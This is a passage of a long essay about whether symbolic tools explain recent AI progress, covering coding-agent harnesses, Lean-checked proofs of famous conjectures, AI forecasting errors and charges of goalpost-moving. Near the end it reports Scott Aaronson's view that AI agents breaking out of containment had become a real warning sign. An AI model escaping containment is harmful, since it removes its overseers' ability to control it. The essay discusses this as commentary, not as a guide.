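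Marcus also wrote that OpenAI had adopted symbolic tools "quietly". A commenter on Hacker News objected that OpenAI had shown off Codex, a model that writes programs, in 2021. OpenAI had also announced Code Interpreter.

Marcus made a much bigger claim in April 2026, after the source code leaked for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses a language model to read, write and test software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that the product owed its success to symbolic code instead of scaling. As proof he cited the file print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line kernel. Much of it was "a big IF-THEN conditional" with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He said the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised this approach at once, and called it "massive vindication" for himself and hundreds of other researchers.

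Marcus admitted in a footnote that the symbolic code was "a mess". One of his readers agreed and thought that a single function of more than 3,000 lines showed how badly the tool writes code. The number of branches measures how complicated the code is, but Marcus didn't show what the branches control.

### What a harness does

Print.ts is part of Claude Code's harness. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a calendar app crashes in some years. A typical harness works like this:

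1. It puts together a prompt containing the request, some general instructions and a list of tools, such as "read a file", "edit a file" and "run a command".
2. It runs the model on the prompt. The model replies with a request to search the program's files for the word "February".
3. The harness recognises this as a tool request, checks that the user allows it, and runs the search.
4. It adds the search results to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may now ask to open a file, change a line or run the app's tests.
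5. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the harness shows that reply to the user.

Programmers also write rules to shorten prompts that have grown too long, deal with lost connections and block dangerous commands. A harness may need hundreds of branches for these tasks, but none of them has to diagnose the leap-year bug. The model does that and chooses the tools. The tools carry out its instructions exactly and return information it lacks, such as whether the tests now pass.

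Some harnesses supply part of the reasoning. The software that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi gave its model the strategy and chose each move by vote. In the Tufts robot study that Marcus welcomed, a symbolic planner worked out the moves. Claude Code leaves far more of the reasoning to the model.

A simple way to test Marcus's explanation is to keep the harness the same and change the model. The 2025 research harness mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines of Python and only lets a model run commands. GPT-4o solved about 22% of a standard set of 500 real software problems with it, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with an unchanged standard harness also rose greatly in 2026. Both coding models needed a harness to edit files, but the harness doesn't explain the improvement.

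Symbolic software may still explain some of it indirectly. Companies train models on programming problems by running the code and rewarding solutions that pass the tests. Marcus suspected in 2025 that most companies also used symbolic rules to generate training data.

### What would count against the claim?

Marcus relies on a definition from François Chollet, who wrote on X that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. Read loosely, that definition covers nearly every AI product. Even GPT-2, which Marcus classes as a pure language model, needed an ordinary program to run the network in a loop, one token at a time. If that loop doesn't make GPT-2 a hybrid, a longer loop isn't enough to make Claude Code one. A better reason to call Claude Code a hybrid is that an interpreter computes part of the answer, whereas GPT-2's loop only passed text along. That standard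 counts the Python a model runs, but not the routine tasks that make up much of a harness, the software around the model.

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI don't agree on a definition either. Scientific American calls it "blurry" and quotes Marcus saying the term covers "a very large universe". Belle and Marcus acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that there are many ways to build such systems. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) presents the approach as an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its steps), alignment through reinforcement learning, and ever more computing power. Companies built o3 and Claude with these kinds of methods, so it is doubtful that the models' success vindicates neurosymbolic AI in his sense.

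The claim can be tested if it is about a particular design. The first three rows of the table follow Scientific American's classification, and the fourth comes from the definition Marcus gave in Noema.

| How the parts fit together | Example | What would count against the symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic program makes practice problems for a network | AlphaGeometry, a geometry system from Google DeepMind | A network trained without them does as well |
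| A network guides a symbolic search | AlphaGo | A network does as well without the search |
| A network calls a symbolic tool as it works | o3 with Python | The same network does as well without the tool |
| A network learns to manipulate symbols internally | None that both sides accept | No test score; researchers would have to look inside the network |

Marcus's crossword comparison doesn't settle the third test, because he compared o3 with a different model. The Grok 4 result comes closer, since the same model scored higher with tools, although those tools included web search. But such a result shows only that tools help with a task, which few defenders of deep learning would deny. It doesn't show that tools, rather than better networks, caused recent progress.

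Richard Sutton's remark that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake" applies more to some designs than to others. A Python interpreter has no built-in knowledge of particular problems such as crosswords or calendars. Models can use it for almost anything and can learn from experience when to do so, which fits Sutton's preference for general methods. The hand-written rules in a harness are closer to what he warned about, and the performance of a 100-line harness suggests that good models don't need many of them.

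Explicit rules can also work without a neural network. AlexNot, a 2026 solver for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, is purely symbolic. It supports the case for hybrids indirectly, by showing that symbolic methods can help solve puzzles meant to resist memorisation. But it doesn't show that adding a network would help, or that its rules would work on other tasks.

### Paper, pencil and Python

Marcus presents the use of code as a defeat for the neural-network tradition. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a summer 2026 essay on Infinite Faculty, Andrew Lampinen replied that researchers in this tradition had expected it for 40 years. He cited a 1986 book chapter by David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which argued that people are good at recognising patterns but not naturally good at logic. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but most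 people can work it out on paper by writing down one small result at a time. The symbols stay on the page, so the brain only has to recognise the next step. With practice, people learn to do some of this in their heads.

On this view, a model that calls Python is doing what a person does when working through a problem with pencil and paper. *Hume's Externalist Gambit* makes a philosophical version of this argument, that external structure gives a mind built on association the features that opponents say such a mind lacks.

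In Lampinen's first study, volunteers worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then did little better than chance on formal questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish false proofs, which would be surprising if human reasoning relied on a mechanism that applies rules perfectly. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) argues more broadly that recent neural networks undermine the traditional case for symbols in the mind.

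None of this shows that people lack internal rules, since a person could have them and still apply them badly. Marcus's 1999 study of babies is evidence that people pick up some abstract patterns without pencils or schooling. But Marcus and Lampinen would both expect a neural network to do better with Python than without it, so the success of Code Interpreter can't settle their disagreement.

Marcus has a fair complaint about Hinton's later views. According to Marcus, Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Companies now give their models programs to use, and this has improved the models. Also in 2018, Marcus compared deep learning to one tool in a toolbox, and this part of his advice has held up well.

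### Silver in Lean, gold in ordinary language

Mathematics is a better test, because AI systems have worked on similar problems both with and without a proof checker. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's language model suggested proof steps in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Lean checked whether each step was valid and what was left to prove, and a search program explored the promising steps. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

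In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) called this one of the few AI reports he had liked lately. But he complained that having people translate the problems into formal language first was "a kind of cheat". He concluded that AGI could not be reached without neurosymbolic AI, and that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work".

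A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, which met the gold-medal standard. This time nobody had to translate the questions. The models read the official versions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. OpenAI said its model had no tools. Lampinen pointed out that performance had improved after the developers removed the symbolic structure.

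The table lists this result as counting against a symbolic search, at least for Olympiad problems. The comparison isn't clean, because the underlying models had also had a year to improve. Lean wasn't necessary for reaching gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems, but it wasn't an obstacle either, since a company called Harmonic reached that standard with a system that produced its proofs in Lean.

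Neither OpenAI nor Google published enough detail to rule out that they had used formal proofs in training. But DeepSeek soon released an open model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that reached the same standard on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek trained it using a language model that graded written proofs, and taught it to check its own proofs for mistakes, which it could do, though not perfectly.

### Who did what in 2026?

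The proofs of 2026 are much harder to attribute, because most of them involve a model, experts and Lean. A simple theorem shows what Lean can add. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone has to notice that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then

a + b = 2(m + n)

Lean confirms that the two sides are equal. Its routines could find a step this easy without help, but not a proof of a famous conjecture. For hard theorems, a person or a model has to supply the ideas and break the argument into steps small enough for Lean to check.

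| Result in 2026 | The model | People | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Found a counterexample | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic ran the model and announced the result | Not needed |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Found and reviewed a partial result | Gave encouragement, then checked the work | Checked a version written afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | OpenAI's system found the proof | Had developed related methods; credit is disputed | Checked a formal version |
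| Navier–Stokes without a force, November | Did much of the work | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster led the project | Checked a formal version |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Supplied a decisive idea and much of the argument | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work | Checked the proof, which exists only in Lean |

The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that polynomial formulas of a certain kind can always be undone by other polynomial formulas. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model. The counterexample was short enough for a social-media post, and checking it takes only algebra. Terence Tao thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

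The August result concerned the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet the work, while people did little more than tell it to "keep going". Anthropic says the copies also searched for counterexamples and re-proved the finding from scratch, and two of its mathematicians then examined the work. A later Lean version certified the result, but Lean had no reported part in discovering it.

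People contributed much more to the work on fluids. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster released results on equations related to Navier–Stokes, using an approach that Tao (2026) credited to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. AI had contributed significantly to the arguments, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them. A few hours after the release, OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes proof. De Toffoli and Duede write that a heated dispute followed over how much people and AI had each contributed.

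Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. But a Lean check covers only what is in the Lean file. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written proof. Lean can therefore verify the theorem without verifying the written proof.

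Ordinary software both checked the November proof for the case without an outside force and supplied the starting point it needed. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains the strategy of computing an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one exists close to it.

In the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Claude divided the work differently again. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is based on a method from a simpler setting that uses how many times certain polynomials vanish at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this vanishing. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating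 it through a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets the credit, but crediting Claude also reduces his own share.

He released about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read them all, but within a day volunteers had established that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

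- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- It proves exactly that statement, and not one with quietly altered definitions.
- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Formal proofs show that two of the checkers can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code. One checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

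This is good evidence for part of Marcus's case. He has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic systems to make their output trustworthy, and here a symbolic system did that on an enormous scale. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. But being able to check a proof doesn't explain how a model found it, since people had Lean for more than a decade without proving the Riemann hypothesis.

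Models have also taken over much of the translation that Marcus called a cheat in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude translated the proof of that theorem into Lean in about eleven days in August 2026. The human proof relies on centuries of published work, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include even the trivial steps that people skip. Claude, a neural network, was writing the exact, deeply nested symbolic expressions that critics had expected neural networks to struggle with.

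### Marcus's response, and whether the methods will transfer

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of new results from an unreleased model. The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that would work nowhere else. OpenAI hadn't given a failure rate or said whether the model wrote each proof in one go or kept revising it with feedback from the Lean proof checker.

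These were good questions. A model that solves 377 problems out of 500 is very different from one that solves 377 out of 50,000, but a list of successes would look the same for both. Torres cites a Quanta report that there were 377 results and that most came from a single prompt. If so, people gave the model little guidance on those problems, but the report doesn't include the number of failures.

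The mathematician Timothy Gowers also saw limits to what models could do. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would be producing many more results, given their speed. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly, and the October release came less than two months later. He also rejected the idea that models could only find counterexamples, though most of their famous successes until then had been counterexamples.

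In his post of 22 November on the Riemann proof, Marcus gave much of the credit to Alpöge, to Lean and to Mathlib, Lean's library of more than two million lines of existing mathematics. He called Lean a "solving system", which makes it sound as if Lean found the proof. The new proof is also roughly eight times as long as Mathlib, which it builds on. The human guidance suggests that Claude wasn't yet an independent mathematician, but it isn't evidence for neurosymbolic AI.

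Marcus added that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. That is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of the theta lifts, although other mathematicians have not yet worked out which ideas are new and important. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

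Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is odd, because he cites it as an example of brute force that didn't generalise, yet it was one of symbolic AI's greatest successes. Deep Blue had no neural network, and combined a huge search with hand-written, hand-tuned rules for judging positions. Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September, calling the Navier–Stokes results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) use it to ask what mathematicians will do once machines can answer their hardest problems, not to argue that the machines are limited.

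Marcus's doubts about transfer to other fields are harder to dismiss, because most fields have no proof checker like Lean. He quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made nearly the same distinction and found it alarming. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

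Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore roughly agree on where these methods should work, but not on how much that matters. The Olympiad results of 2025 suggest that the methods may also work beyond proofs that Lean can check, since DeepSeek trained a model with a fallible grader that read ordinary prose. But a grader can check a written proof line by line, while a company may wait years to find out whether a contract was good.

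## Do AI forecasters misjudge what intelligence is?

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many researchers have since made similar forecasts and been just as wrong. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blamed these errors on four mistaken ideas about intelligence. She had watched AI go through a boom and a collapse. When she finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

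If she is right, forecasters will keep promising too much until they understand intelligence better. But since 2021 they have also sometimes underestimated progress by a wide margin.

### Four fallacies

One mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. IBM called Watson, its quiz-playing program, "a first step into cognitive systems", and others said much the same about Deep Blue and GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Both Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell thought common sense was what these programs lacked.

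People also assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. But recognising your mother takes less than a second only because your brain does a great deal of work you never notice. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this skill to a billion years of evolution, and called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People make a similar mistake when they assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine.

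Mitchell next criticizes the use of human words for what programs do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. When programs beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, there were headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The test covered only a narrow version of the skill, and some programs could do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

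The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a large enough computer with the right software would be intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton once said that the biggest networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell answered with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that human thought depends on perception, movement and emotion. This research is about people, so it doesn't establish that a machine needs a body to do the same work.

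### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Mitchell argued only that AI is harder than people think. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove mathematically that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. It calls the problem intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow explosively as situations become more complex.

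They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A string of n binary digits describes each situation, s. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, only some, B_s, are things a person might do in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

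Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction is the probability that a blindly picked behaviour is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that can shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, blind picking succeeds 25% of the time. With 100-digit situations and a margin of 1/n², the program has to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

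The proof depends on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets pairs (x, y), where x is a string of digits and y is 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. Encryption gives some intuition for why. If y is a digit of a coded message, a short program containing the key predicts it perfectly, but y looks random to anyone without the key.

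The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as what a person did.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one, because the method would have found something better than chance.
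5. Ingenia has now quickly solved a puzzle that nobody can solve quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This protects the conclusion from nearly any evidence, so a great deal depends on whether the proof is sound.

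The proof fails, at least as a proof about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that Ingenia's method has to work on records of what people do, but the proof applies it to arbitrary pairs of strings, which could come from a code designed to be unbreakable. A method might learn human behaviour well without being able to break such codes. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn everything learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

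Guerzhoy also showed that the argument would rule out too much. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

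Real data have structure. Someone choosing a chess move follows the rules of chess, and neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to resemble each other. A convolutional network learns images well because its design suits that structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method's built-in assumptions suit it. Children are an obvious difficulty, because they learn to behave like the adults around them, presumably by starting with helpful assumptions. Nobody has shown that engineers can't find assumptions that work as well.

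Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something can be possible in principle and hopeless in practice, and that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But they claimed much more than that. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up article in a psychology journal, repeats the claim and predicts that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. It also says that careful tests, or even commonsense questions, easily expose the decoys. That second claim can be checked, and it is getting harder to defend. AI systems took less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3, a careful test of this kind.

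Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue that AGI is impossible, but on the grounds that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores partly because the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Leaks are a problem for benchmarks, but they can't explain a proof of a theorem that no human had proved. Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, though, is about open-ended environments, and mathematics isn't one. Even if they are right, a machine can be useful or dangerous without a model that captures everything about people, just as a chess program can win without predicting its opponent's moods.

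### Fair tests of machines

Cognitive scientists have also made one of the best arguments in defense of machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows English.

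Psychologists who studied babies learned that failing a task doesn't always mean lacking the ability it is meant to test. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when they watched a puppet show in which an object floated in mid-air, they stared at it for longer, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, and had dropped their toys because they couldn't control their hands well. Sometimes a fairer test confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words but never the grammar.

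Firestone proposed three ways to make tests of machines equally fair, each based on work with image-recognition networks:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a simulated human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also took it for a dog.
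- *Give people the machine's limits.* Networks labelled certain meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which looks absurd. But the networks had to pick a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- *Give each a suitable version of the task.* People recognise a small piece of a photograph until it shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, until researchers let them work with pieces chosen to suit networks instead of people. Then they failed suddenly too.

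These rules don't excuse every machine error. One of Firestone's examples of odd errors is an overturned school bus labelled a snowplow, which Marcus later used in Nautilus, but "school bus" was on the list of available labels. Firestone also could not explain away a failure to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed about six examples, while the best of nine networks did no better than chance after a million.

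The distinction also applies to language models. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that discarded its reasoning after each move, so that score partly measured forgetting that the testers had imposed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against overlooking such obstacles and against dismissing a model's method as fake just because people would use a different one. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the related bias of comparing machines with an idealised person "anthropofabulation". Apple's Tower of Hanoi study tested no people, which made this mistake easy to make.

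The blog post *Performance and Competence* describes the opposite warning, from Rodney Brooks. If a person performs one difficult intellectual task well, we can reasonably expect them to manage many others, but the same inference fails for machines. Brooks and Firestone are both right, because a machine's success or failure at one task is weaker evidence about its other abilities than a person's would be.

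### Forecasts that were too bold and too timid

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known recent example of overconfidence. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa in Works in Progress. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

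That defence is fair but incomplete, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa's article cites a study in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need someone who is legally responsible for the diagnosis. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of staff.

The forecasts about mathematics went wrong in the other direction. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, released in 2021. Its makers extrapolated from existing models and estimated that reaching even 40% would take around 10³⁵ parameters, far more than anyone could build. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the results of a forecasting contest he had commissioned. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52%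 by June 2025. Steinhardt wrote that the pace they predicted "just seems wild to me".

In June 2022, Google's Minerva actually scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters (about 5 × 10¹¹), making nearly four years of predicted progress in one year. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of its many answers. The extrapolation failed because it assumed that only size would change. Marcus often criticizes believers in scaling for that assumption, but here it made people too pessimistic.

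In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute asked them when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

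| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work within 20 years | Nothing close to this by 1980 | Too bold |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Funding collapsed twice by about 1990 | Too bold |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists in five years, so stop training them | Record number of training places in 2025 | Too bold |
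| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too timid |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal standard in July 2025 | Too timid |
| Metaculus, November 2026: Riemann hypothesis settled in 2035 | Proved days later | Too timid |

A table like this can't show which kind of error is more common, because people remember spectacular failures. Mitchell's own list has the same weakness, since nearly all its examples are of optimists. Steinhardt's contest and the institute's tournament are better evidence, because forecasters gave probabilities on questions fixed in advance and the results were published whichever way they came out. However, much of the tournament can't be checked yet, because many of its questions were about catastrophes and human extinction, some as late as 2100.

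One prediction Mitchell quoted also looks more plausible now. In 2008 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether it has depends on the definition, but few people in 2021 would have expected this to be debatable by now. AI researchers' forecasts have also moved closer to Legg's. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues a year later, that date was 2047.

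The errors seem to follow a pattern. The overoptimistic forecasts in the table were about whole jobs or everything people do, and the promises about self-driving cars were of the same kind. The overly cautious ones were about problems with definite answers. Companies can train a model on such problems and easily check the results, whereas a job includes many tasks that nobody has turned into a test. This supports Mitchell's warning against inferring general ability from a narrow success, but not the view that progress on narrow tasks will be slower than experts expect.

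### Can the fallacies predict anything?

Mitchell's arguments mostly explain forecasting errors after the event. The clearest predictions come from her idea that things easy for people are hard for machines, and they have had mixed success. She listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, which proved truer than she could have known. She also listed making sense of what they see, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation among the hardest. ChatGPT came out about a year and a half later. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Although the chats were short, the result counts against her claim about conversation.

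The same idea can explain forecasts that were too timid, though Mitchell used it only to explain overconfidence. Someone who assumes that what is hard for people is hard for machines will expect machines to fail at Olympiad problems because most people do. The superforecasters may have reasoned this way. If so, correcting the fallacy would have made their AI forecasts more optimistic.

The first-step fallacy is much less useful in advance. Mitchell quoted a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" alongside similar remarks about Deep Blue. Deep Blue led to little further progress, but GPT-3's successors write software, discuss the law and prove theorems. Some systems described as first steps do turn out to be first steps, and the fallacy offers no way to tell which ones will. The claim about bodies has done no better so far, because language models without bodies have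 gone much further in mathematics and programming than it would suggest. It may still prove right about physical work.

Warnings about words can stop people from misreading results, but they don't predict anything by themselves. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper Libération, the machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and says the label "artificial intelligence" was bound to cause hysteria. He is right that such names encourage people to imagine more than anyone has built. But calling an idea science fiction also substitutes a label for an argument. McDermott's advice to give a system a meaningless name like G0034 and then look at what it does applies to both sides.

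Mitchell's recent work follows that advice more closely than her 2021 essay did. In October 2025 she and her colleagues published tests of reasoning models on simple puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, asking the models to state the rule as well as give the answer. On text versions, the best model matched people's accuracy, but its rules often relied on superficial features that the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. On image versions, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability on the text puzzles and understated it on the image puzzles.

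The emphasis of her public position has also shifted. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, introduces a conversation with her that includes an AI test they both used to like and now have mixed feelings about. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and how researchers could measure its abilities better. The claim that AI reasons differently from people is easier to defend than a claim about how hard AI is, but it leaves the forecasting problem open, because a machine can reason unlike a person and still do a job sooner than anyone expected.

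## Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People once thought that only humans could master chess. After Deep Blue won in 1997, they said the same of Go. Wright (2026) gives poetry as a later example in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*. Supporters of deep learning accuse its critics of the same habit of demanding a new test whenever a machine passes the old one.

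The accusation is fair if a critic names a task that the method can't do, the method does it, and the critic then names another task without becoming any less confident. The confidence matters most, because nobody has to stop at one test. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that neural networks can't reason reliably. She thinks they have a 10% chance of passing a certain test if she is right, and a 60% chance if she is wrong. If they pass, her confidence should fall to

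(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

If they pass a second, independent test of the same kind, her confidence should fall to 20%. If she is still 90% sure, either she never thought the tests showed much or she is ignoring the results.

Replacing a test is reasonable when it turns out to measure the wrong thing. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play chess without general intelligence, so people were right to look for a better test. But anyone replacing a test needs evidence against it besides the fact that a machine has passed it.

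### The "neverending shell game"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the accusation in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* on 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. He recalled that he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say that before AI could take over the world, there would be clear warnings, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving a Millennium Prize problem, and that would be the time to panic.

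Aaronson thought both warnings had now arrived. He complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, forget that they used to deny it, and promise to rethink everything when it does something else. He suggested asking whether the past few weeks' news would have looked, twenty years earlier, like the start of runaway AI progress. Applying this test to himself, he concluded that he had been wrong.

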